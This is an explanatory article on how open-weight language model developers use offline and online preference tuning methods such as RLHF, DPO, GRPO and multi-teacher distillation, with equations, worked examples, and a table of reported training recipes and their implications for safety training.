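# Which preference tuning methods open-weight developers use, and what that means for safety

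## What is preference tuning, and how do offline and online methods differ?

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from judgements about which of several answers to the same prompt is better. It normally follows a stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers use it to make a model more helpful and truthful, to set its tone, and to teach it which requests to refuse. In online methods, the model writes new answers throughout training, and the training adjusts it according to their scores. The original online method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the answers. Offline methods use a fixed set of judged answers that the developer assembled beforehand. The most common is direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023.

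Much of what outsiders know about these methods comes from the technical reports that developers of open-weight models often publish. The choice of method also has longer-lasting consequences for these models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded and begun to modify. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a single RLHF pipeline in 2022 and 2023, open recipes built around DPO in 2024, and a turn to large-scale reinforcement learning after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In 2026 several developers began to train many specialist models and merge them into one. Much of the newer reinforcement learning takes its reward from a program that checks answers rather than from human preferences.

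### From a pretrained model to an assistant

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it has not been specifically trained to answer people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

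Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. The developer collects prompts with good answers, and the model trains on them as it did in pretraining, by raising the probability of each token in the example. This works well for teaching the format and manner of an assistant. Its weakness is that the SFT loss, the quantity that training minimizes, has no term that penalizes bad answers. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small model on only the better answers from a public preference dataset and tracked the probability of the worse ones. Training the model to sound like an assistant made both kinds of answer more likely, and some of the worse answers ended up likelier than the better ones.

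Preference tuning supplies the missing contrast between better and worse responses. The data is also easier to collect, because most people can pick the better of two summaries more easily than they can write a good one.

Since late 2024, many recipes have added a third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to problems that have a definite solution. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and documented the whole sequence for a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1. SFT used about 939,000 prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO used about 271,000 preference pairs and RLVR used about 30,000 prompts. That model's average score on the team's benchmarks rose from 60.6 after SFT to 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after RLVR. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school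 mathematics problems, rose from 76.2 to 84.3 to 87.6. Most of the general gain came from preference tuning, while RLVR added a little in the areas it targeted.

A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Suppose a user asks how to read their girlfriend's messages without her finding out. One answer explains how to install hidden monitoring software on her phone. The other declines, points out that secretly monitoring another adult's phone is illegal in many places, and offers to help with a conversation about trust. A labeller marks the refusal as chosen and the instructions as rejected. The pair doesn't include the labeller's reason or how much worse the rejected answer is. If the labeller swapped the two marks, the same algorithm would train the model to comply.

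The criteria for preference labels have varied in practice. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, even if a request was potentially harmful, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. The labeller can also be a model. For the Tülu 3 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for harmlessness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one.

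### The three steps of RLHF

The recipe that later methods simplify or replace is that of InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the model trained on a set of about 13,000 prompts.

In the second step the labellers compared answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. On these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a copy of the SFT model altered to put out a single number in place of text. Write r(x, y) for the score it gives to answer y on prompt x, y<sub>c</sub> for the chosen answer and y<sub>r</sub> for the rejected one. The training minimises

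$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean that either answer has a 50% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. This way of linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, and it reappears in DPO. The data behind it is noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a test that split them into groups, reward models predicted the choices of the group they had trained on with about 72% accuracy and those of an unseen group with about 70%.

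The third step was reinforcement learning. On about 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels at all, the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the model to score higher. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here D is the collection of prompts, and x is a prompt drawn from it. π is the model being trained (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning), and y is an answer that π has just generated. 𝔼 is the average over these prompts and answers. The reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, is a frozen copy of the model taken after SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and is zero when the two agree. β is a positive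 number that sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgments, and its scores become unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. Without a penalty, training would favour whatever text scored highest, however strange. InstructGPT's final version added another term, which mixed in ordinary pretraining text, because RLHF had lowered the model's scores on some public benchmarks.

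Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the algorithm that made the adjustment. For each token in an answer, PPO needs an "advantage", an estimate of how much better or worse the result was than expected at that point. The expectation comes from another network, the value model, which is typically about as large as the language model. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. It also clips each change, so that once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction (20% in Tülu 3's settings) from its value when the model wrote the answer, moving it further in the same direction brings no additional gain. A full PPO run therefore uses the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and the value model.

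InstructGPT's results made the recipe famous. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

This procedure is called "online" because the model generates new answers during training. The term does not mean that people watch the run, and the human judgements behind each answer's score may be months old. A developer can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved model. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons came from models that had only been through SFT.

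### DPO: the same objective without the reinforcement learning

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective and showed that, on paper, one can solve it directly. For any reward r, the best possible model is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula weights each answer by the reference model's probability for it, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. With β at 0.1, every extra 0.1 of reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 2.7. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require summing over every answer the model could write, so the formula can't be used directly for training.

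The next move is to turn it around. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome Z(x) is still present, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is the reward model's own loss with the language model standing in for the reward model:

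$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over all the pairs in the dataset. There is no separate reward model, no value model and no writing of answers during the run. A training step needs only the probabilities that two models assign to two existing texts.

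For example, suppose β = 0.1 and the model starts out identical to the reference. It gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −55 (logarithms are convenient because whole answers have tiny probabilities). Both ratios in the formula are 1, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. After some training, the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen by 2 to −48, and that of the rejected one has fallen by 5 to −60. The difference between these changes is 7, which β scales down to 0.7, so the loss is now −log σ(0.7), or about 0.403. The chosen answer has become about 7 times more likely than it was, and the rejected one about 150 times less likely.

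The loss depends only on the gap, so it would still be 0.403 if the chosen answer had fallen to −52 and the rejected one to −64. Researchers call this side effect, in which the chosen answer becomes less likely, "likelihood displacement".

DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the model orders wrongly, while pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin have little influence on the next update. In the example, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.33. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

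The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF are equivalent at the optimum if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the data is good enough. They differ in real training runs, which stop short of the optimum and have limited data. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO's penalty for drifting holds only at the final solution and doesn't restrain the model during training, whereas PPO applies the penalty to each new answer. They also give a formal result about coverage, the range of answers in the data. To be sure of reaching the best model, offline methods need data that covers the answers any candidate model might give, while online methods need data that covers only the answers the best model would give.

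The request about the girlfriend's phone shows why. During training, the model might drift towards a kind of answer that appears in none of the pairs, such as a refusal followed by the instructions anyway. An offline run cannot correct that answer because it trains only on the pairs. In an online run, the model will eventually produce the answer and have it scored, though whether the score is right depends on the reward model.

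Many variants of DPO soon followed. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which replaces pairs with a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" on each answer. ORPO, from Hong and colleagues, adds a small penalty on the rejected answer to the SFT loss, which removes the need for a reference model and a separate SFT stage. SimPO also drops the reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, which reduces the effect of length, and requires the chosen answer to win by a set margin. IPO keeps the reference model but replaces DPO's loss with a squared loss that targets a fixed margin, so training doesn't reward widening the gap between the two answers beyond that margin.

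These differences may matter less than their number suggests. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert judges that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. The Tülu 3 experiments only partly support this. On one dataset and one early model, the best length-normalised DPO run averaged 57.3, plain DPO 55.2 and the better of two SimPO runs 52.9, against 55.7 for the model before any preference tuning. But length-normalised DPO alone ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 as the team varied β, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, so a poor setting could lower the score more than a poor choice of variant.

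### GRPO and rewards from a checker

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a simplification of PPO that keeps the fresh answers and removes the value model. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's own average serves as the expectation against which each answer counts as good or bad:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

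where G is the number of answers, r<sub>i</sub> the reward of answer i, and A<sub>i</sub> its advantage, which applies to every token in it.

If a model gives four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first and last are right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1, and the update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be about +1.7 and the others' about −0.6, so the update would reinforce a rare success more strongly. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is one reason to use large groups, and DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO uses less memory than PPO because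 it keeps only two sets of language-model weights, the current model and the reference, while PPO needs a third for the value function.

DeepSeek's first version still scored answers with a learned reward model, though one trained on whether answers were correct rather than on what people preferred. Later users often drop the reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets the reward to 1 if a checker finds the answer equivalent to the known solution and 0 otherwise. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also uses a rule-based checker, and it leaves out the KL penalty. Only clipping then restrains the updates, and it limits the size of each step but not how far the model can move in total from where it started.

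RLVR is the general name for this use of checkers, whatever the algorithm. Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model's score in the RLHF objective with a function that returns a fixed reward (they used 10) if the answer passes a test and 0 if it fails. They trained with PPO on mathematics problems with known solutions and on instructions that a short program can verify, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Such a test cannot determine whether the refusal in the phone example was the better reply, so RLVR has tended to supplement preference tuning where the aim is good conduct.

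### Three separate questions

Preference tuning methods can differ in whether the answers are generated during training or fixed beforehand, what judges them, and which algorithm uses those judgements to update the model. People often blur these distinctions by using "RLHF", "PPO" and "online" interchangeably, and likewise "DPO" and "offline".

*DeepSeekMath* compares two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions. One version used solutions sampled once from the starting model, while the other kept sampling from the model as it changed. The two performed similarly early in training, when the model still resembled its starting point, but the version trained on fresh samples later performed clearly better. Neither version used a reward model, PPO or human preferences, so the advantage came from the fresh samples alone.

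*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes who wrote the answers from whether the dataset is fixed. It calls data on-policy if the current model wrote it and off-policy if it came from elsewhere. Tülu 3's preference data included 19,444 pairs in which one of the two answers came from the SFT model that was about to be trained with DPO. Those answers were on-policy when the run began, but the run was still offline because the dataset was fixed, and the answers matched the model's current output less closely with each update. Adding these pairs gave better results than using only pairs written by other models.

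Using the PPO loss does not by itself make training online. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with a version of PPO that used only fixed data, with a reward of +1 for each chosen answer and −1 for each rejected one. They conceded that "PPO" was a loose name for a method that never samples answers from the model during training. It did as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters.

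Conversely, DPO can be made more online. A developer can have the current model write new answers, have a person or a model judge them, run DPO on the resulting pairs, and repeat. Raheja and Pochhi describe this as turning DPO into an online algorithm. This process is partly online and partly offline, because the model writes new answers at the start of each round but trains on that same set until the next. It is close to online training when each round uses a few hundred prompts, and mostly offline when there are only two or three rounds in total.

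Feedback can also come from a stronger or more specialised teacher model, as in on-policy distillation, which Lambert and Timbers find in several of the 2026 recipes. The student model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's.

| Method | Answers during the run | What judges them | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF as in InstructGPT | Fresh | Reward model trained on human rankings | PPO |
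| Ordinary DPO | Fixed | Labels from people or another model | DPO loss |
| DPO in rounds | Fresh each round, fixed within it | Labels from people or another model | DPO loss |
| PPO on fixed data | Fixed | +1 for chosen, −1 for rejected | PPO loss |
| GRPO as first published | Fresh | Reward model trained on correctness | GRPO |
| RLVR in Tülu 3 | Fresh | Checking program | PPO |
| GRPO with a checker | Fresh | Checking program | GRPO |
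| On-policy distillation | Fresh | Teacher model's probabilities | Matching the teacher (KL) |

GRPO with a checker is online reinforcement learning but not RLHF, because the reward doesn't use anyone's preferences. GRPO becomes online RLHF when a reward model trained on preferences supplies the scores. In the model card, the short description published with the weights, developers may mention only "GRPO" or "RL". Readers can then infer that the model probably generated the answers during training, but not whether anyone's judgement of harmful requests was used.

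## Which methods do the large open-weight developers report?

Among large open-weight developers, the recipes that relied only on offline tuning date from 2024, when Meta used DPO without online reinforcement learning for Llama 3 and Alibaba used a similar recipe for Qwen2. All 21 recipes from 2025 and 2026 in the table below include reinforcement learning on newly generated answers. A few of them still use DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning.

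Developers describe the order of their training stages more fully than they describe their rewards or their safety training.

### Llama 2, Llama 3 and the DPO recipes of 2024

Meta trained Llama 2, released in July 2023, with a longer version of the InstructGPT recipe. Lambert and Timbers summarize the process as SFT followed by several rounds of RLHF, each consisting of rejection sampling and then PPO. In rejection sampling, the model generates several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the model trains on the best one as if it were a demonstration. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, so instructions for secretly reading a girlfriend's messages could score well on helpfulness but badly on safety.

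Llama 3, released a year later, did not use PPO. Meta ran six rounds of training. In each round, it trained a reward model, sampled several answers per prompt, used the best ones for SFT, and finished with DPO. Each round started from the best models of the previous one. Lambert and Timbers describe the recipe as having no online reinforcement learning because the reward model only filtered data. The recipe was still less offline than a single DPO run on an old dataset, because each round used answers from recent models.

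Alibaba trained Qwen2 in much the same way, according to the blog post *Reviewing Post-Training Techniques from Recent Open LLMs*. It used a reward model to rank several answers from the current model, formed preference pairs from the ranking, trained the model on those pairs with DPO, and then repeated the cycle. Alibaba also changed the optimiser to blend weights from an earlier version of the model into each update, to limit how much preference tuning made the model forget.

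The same post describes an unusual use of DPO in Microsoft's Phi-4. Microsoft searched the model's answers for "pivotal" tokens, where the chance of eventually reaching a correct solution jumps or drops. It estimated that chance by running a checker on many completions from each point, then focused the preference pairs on those tokens. This was offline tuning with a verifiable signal, since no person or model had to judge which answer they preferred. The post also notes that none of the model reports it covers tested these techniques in isolation, so their separate contributions are unknown.

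### DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning

The Allen Institute for AI kept Tülu 3's order of training stages (SFT, DPO, RLVR) for Olmo 3 in late 2025, but changed what went into each stage. It trained the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, on about 2.25 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and about 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts.

In those pairs, the chosen answer to each prompt came from Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Nobody compared the two answers, because the team assumed the larger model's would usually be better. More SFT on the larger model's answers had made Olmo worse, but the same answers became useful once the team paired them with poorer ones. DPO here taught reasoning through the difference in ability between the two models, and people's preferences played little part.

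The last stage, called RLVR, used a modified GRPO. Programs checked the mathematics, code and instruction-following tasks. About a fifth of the prompts were general chat, where no program could verify the rewards. Another language model scored those answers between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing them with a reference answer.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) shows the same order still in use in September 2026. The developers trained Instella-MoE, a fully open model with 16 billion parameters, using SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The final reasoning version averaged 73.2 on their benchmarks, compared with 72.0 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think.

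### DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with SFT and then reinforcement learning using GRPO, with no DPO stage in Lambert and Timbers's account. For R1, released a month later, DeepSeek first experimented with applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without SFT, and used the resulting model (R1-Zero) to seed reasoning behaviour for the main run. R1 then went through SFT, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, a second round of SFT on filtered answers, and a final round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train smaller models.

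By V3.2, in December 2025, DeepSeek was training six specialist models with reinforcement learning and using their answers as SFT data for one general model. It finished with a single GRPO run on a mixture of tasks, a step it dropped in V4.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from July 2025, had one joint reinforcement learning stage. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes training in real and synthetic environments, after a large effort to generate examples of tool use. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a technical summary by an outside reader, the rewards came from checkers for mathematics, code and logic puzzles, and from the model's own critiques against written rubrics for other tasks. For the successor, which added images, *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a text-only SFT stage, called "zero-vision SFT", followed by reinforcement learning on text and vision together.

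For GLM-5, in February 2026, Z.ai followed SFT with three stages of reinforcement learning. The first covered reasoning tasks, the second agentic tasks (in which the model acts through tools over many steps), and the third general tasks. Z.ai also used distillation across the stages. According to the survey, neither GLM-5 nor Kimi K2.5 used the multi-teacher method that several rivals adopted that year.

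### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Lambert and Timbers trace multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in January 2026. MOPD combines several specialist models into one student model, which learns from its own mistakes.

The developer first uses SFT to produce a common starting model. According to *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), the developer then makes a copy of this model for each domain and trains it with further SFT, followed by reinforcement learning on that domain's tasks. One copy might become strong at mathematics and another at coding. These specialists are the teachers, and the general model the developer intends to release is the student.

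The student then receives a coding problem and writes a complete answer. The coding teacher processes this answer instead of writing its own, and computes the probability it would assign to every possible next token at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Answers to mathematics problems go to the mathematics teacher, and so on.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the objective as

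$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the student, π<sub>E<sub>i</sub></sub> is teacher i, w<sub>i</sub> is the weight on that teacher and N is the number of teachers. The divergence is the one that serves as a penalty in RLHF, except that it now measures distance from a teacher, and shrinking that distance is the whole aim. Because the student comes first inside the KL term, the average runs over text that the student wrote.

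Suppose that at some point in its answer the student is choosing between two words. It gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is

$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1}\approx 0.31$$

If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence drops to about 0.04.

A version that takes less computation uses only the word the student wrote, and the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that word to the student's. That gives +0.41 for the first word and −1.39 for the second. Weighted by how often the student writes each, the average is −0.31, which is the divergence with its sign reversed. The estimate is right on average, but any single sample can be far off. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for the full vocabulary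 of more than 100,000 tokens at every position. With more than ten teachers, storing all those probabilities would have been impractical, so DeepSeek saved the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputed the probabilities when needed.

In V3.2, the general model learned to imitate finished answers from specialist models, so its training data mostly covered the situations that good answers lead to. MOPD instead gives the student guidance on text it generated itself, including the parts where it has already made a mistake.

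The choice of teacher could affect refusals, because the objective contains no separate term for harm. If the developer sends the request about the girlfriend's phone to a teacher that reliably refuses, the student will become more likely to refuse. If the request goes to a coding specialist that no longer reliably refuses after reinforcement learning, the student will learn from that model's probabilities instead.

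Developers have varied the method. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that Xiaomi's version can mix the teachers' token-by-token signal with a reward for the final outcome. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with two iterations of MOPD, using more than ten teachers and refreshing them for the second. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists SFT, reinforcement learning across several domains, the training of twelve specialists, and MOPD for a model of about 250 billion parameters. Two October reports describe similar sequences. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports SFT, domain-specific reinforcement learning and MOPD for a 320-billion-parameter coding model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports the MOPD stage only for Super, the larger of its two models.

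Xiaomi changed the order of training stages for its next generation. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a short SFT stage, then one large GRPO run on mixed tasks, then distillation from several teachers. Xiaomi calls the revised distillation method MOPD2. In part of it, the student writes only the next turn of a recorded task, and a teacher assesses that turn. A recorded task with ten assistant turns therefore provides ten starting points. Where Xiaomi couldn't design a reliable reward for a domain, it trained the teacher by SFT on synthetic demonstrations instead of domain-specific reinforcement learning.

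Other developers combine specialists differently or don't use them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports training separate domain experts with reinforcement learning and then merging their weights. DeepSeek's team argues that distillation avoids the performance loss that often comes with merging, but its report gives no head-to-head test alongside that argument. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a simpler pipeline of SFT followed by one mixed reinforcement learning stage.

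### Who or what judges the answers

Developers that explain how they compute the reward now base a small part of it on human comparisons and a large part on judgements by models. Lambert observes that current reinforcement learning environments rely heavily on language models to grade tasks that have no checkable answer.

For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek used rules and test cases to supply the reward on tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with the model being trained, which judges answers against written rubrics. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to this judging. The report says people still provided "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". Someone's view of a good answer therefore still enters through the rubrics and annotations, although this isn't RLHF in the InstructGPT sense.

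Even coding rewards can contain preferences. Xiaomi used two schemes for MiMo-V2.6, on separate sets of coding tasks. In the first, a model examined several attempts at a task and wrote rubrics for the solution and for the way the agent worked. A grader later applied them to each new attempt:

$$R=R_{\text{test}}\times S_{\text{solution}}\times S_{\text{behaviour}}$$

R<sub>test</sub> is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. A passing program with rubric scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a reward of 0.72, and one with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.30. A failing program gets 0 regardless of its rubric scores.

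In the second scheme, the grader examined all the attempts at a task together and ranked the ones that passed. Suppose two of four programs pass. The four rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and subtracting it gives each passing program an advantage of +0.5. If the grader assigns the passing programs quality factors of 1 and 0.5, the method shifts their advantages to about +0.67 and +0.33, keeping the total the same. The failing programs keep −0.5 each. The scheme therefore uses preference judgements within online reinforcement learning, made by a model and based on code quality. Reinforcement learning for the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, cost $2.6 million in total, and grading accounted for 12.7% of that.

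NVIDIA still uses the older term, RLHF. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* lists both RLVR and RLHF among the training stages, so training on preferences has its own named stage, separate from training on verifiable rewards.

### Where developers train safety

Llama 2's safety reward model put the issue directly into online training. Later recipes are harder to read on this point.

Olmo 3 is the clearest example because the Allen Institute published the composition of its training data. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, three safety datasets supplied just under 4% of the SFT examples (about 86,000 of 2.25 million) and 6% of the preference pairs (about 11,900 of 200,000). The reinforcement learning data covered mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general chat, with no safety category. The model was therefore trained directly to refuse only before reinforcement learning,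 and any later change in its refusals was a side effect of training on other tasks.

The reinforcement learning mixture for MiMo-V2.6 was 68% coding, 13% aesthetic design, 12% general tool use, 4% cybersecurity and 3% context following. No category covers refusing harmful requests. The cybersecurity portion concerns a capability, which Xiaomi tests with tasks that include reproducing software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Any refusal training would have to come from the SFT stage, the later distillation or examples included in another category.

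*DeepSeek-V4*'s post-training account mentions mathematics and coding teachers but no safety stage or safety teacher. One of the ten or more specialists may have been a safety teacher. The omission is weak evidence about DeepSeek's practice, but it prevents outsiders from tracing how the model learned to refuse.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a different arrangement. Beam's developers trained only two experts, one for agentic work and one for alignment, each with a short SFT phase followed by reinforcement learning, and then combined them with MOPD. Because alignment has its own teacher, one can at least ask which prompts that teacher supervised and how much weight it had. Beam is not among the models in the table.

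### Pan's reading of 13 large-model reports

One attempt to check disclosure systematically comes from Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*. Pan read the reinforcement learning sections of 13 technical reports on open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. The question was whether they mentioned any of 13 recent methods that at least three of seven open-source training frameworks include. (A framework here is a software library for running reinforcement learning on language models.)

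Six reports say the developers used at least one of the methods: MiniMax-M1, MiniMax-M2, GLM-4.5, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking. Two reports introduce a method, and three describe variants under their own names. Some reports fall into more than one of these groups. Four reports mention none of the 13 methods. DeepSeek-R1 and NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron predate most of them, and Kimi K2 kept the objective of an earlier Kimi model. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss, a 117-billion-parameter model from August 2025, gives no detail about the method used.

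Most of the methods are adjustments that keep long training runs stable. GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 both used dynamic sampling, which discards a prompt when the answers in its group are all right or all wrong, because such a group provides no training signal for GRPO. MiniMax introduced CISPO, a different way to limit updates, with M1 and used it again for M2. Pan also found that four reports describe removing the KL penalty.

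Pan's count measures how openly developers describe their optimisers, so a low score doesn't show that a developer trained offline. A report could also mention all 13 methods without making clear where the reward comes from.

The selection of reports matters even more for DPO. A report entered the pool only if its title or abstract mentioned reinforcement learning. This would normally have excluded a large model tuned with DPO alone, so the pool can't show how common such models are. The rule also excluded some models that did use reinforcement learning. Pan gives the example of Qwen3, whose report mentions the technique only in the body. Pan also lists five other large open-weight models whose reports fell outside the pool, including Cohere's Command A and Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE.

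### The recipes side by side

In the table, "offline" means that a recipe has an offline preference stage and no online one, even if the developer refreshed the preference pairs between rounds. "Online" means that the recipe uses reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, and the source named in the last column describes no offline preference stage. "Mixed" recipes have both kinds of stage, and "unclear" ones include reinforcement learning alongside stages that can't be classified from that source. A dash means that the table makes no claim about the rewards, which the developer may still have disclosed.

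| Model and date | Order of stages | What supplied the judgements or rewards | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | SFT → rounds of rejection sampling and PPO | Reward models for helpfulness and safety | Online | Lambert and Timbers |
| Qwen2, June 2024 | SFT → repeated DPO | Reward model ranking answers | Offline | *Reviewing Post-Training Techniques from Recent Open LLMs* |
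| Llama 3, July 2024 | Six rounds of rejection sampling → SFT → DPO | Reward model as a filter | Offline | Lambert and Timbers |
| Tülu 3, Nov 2024 | SFT → DPO → RLVR | GPT-4o ratings, then checkers | Mixed | Lambert and Timbers |
| DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024 | SFT → GRPO | — | Online | Lambert and Timbers |
| DeepSeek-R1, Jan 2025 | SFT → RL → SFT → RL | Mainly checkers | Online | Lambert and Timbers |
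| Qwen3, May 2025 | Includes RL | — | Unclear | Pan |
| MiniMax-M1, June 2025 | Includes RL with CISPO | — | Unclear | Pan |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | SFT → joint RL | Checkers and self-critique | Online | *Read on Kimi-K2* |
| GLM-4.5, Aug 2025 | Includes RL | — | Unclear | Pan |
| gpt-oss, Aug 2025 | Includes RL, without detail | — | Unclear | Pan |
| Olmo 3, late 2025 | SFT → DPO → RLVR | Stronger and weaker models' answers, then checkers and a model judge | Mixed | Lambert and Timbers |
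| DeepSeek-V3.2, Dec 2025 | Six RL specialists → SFT on their answers → GRPO | — | Online | Lambert and Timbers |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, Jan 2026 | SFT → about six specialists → MOPD | Teachers, with optional outcome rewards | Online | Lambert and Timbers |
| Kimi K2.5, Jan 2026 | Text-only SFT → joint text and vision RL | — | Online | Lambert and Timbers |
| GLM-5, Feb 2026 | SFT → reasoning RL → agentic RL → general RL | — | Online | Lambert and Timbers |
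| DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | Specialists by SFT and GRPO → MOPD | Checkers, the model as judge, teachers | Online | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| MiniMax-M2, report May 2026 | Includes RL with CISPO | — | Unclear | Pan |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | SFT → two iterations of MOPD | Teachers | Online | Lambert and Timbers |
| Solar Open 2, July 2026 | SFT → RL → twelve specialists → MOPD | Checkers, teachers | Online | *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* |
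| ZGCM-1, Sept 2026 | SFT → mixed RL | — | Online | *ZGCM-1* |
| Instella-MoE, Sept 2026 | SFT → DPO → RL | — | Mixed | *Instella-MoE Technical Report* |
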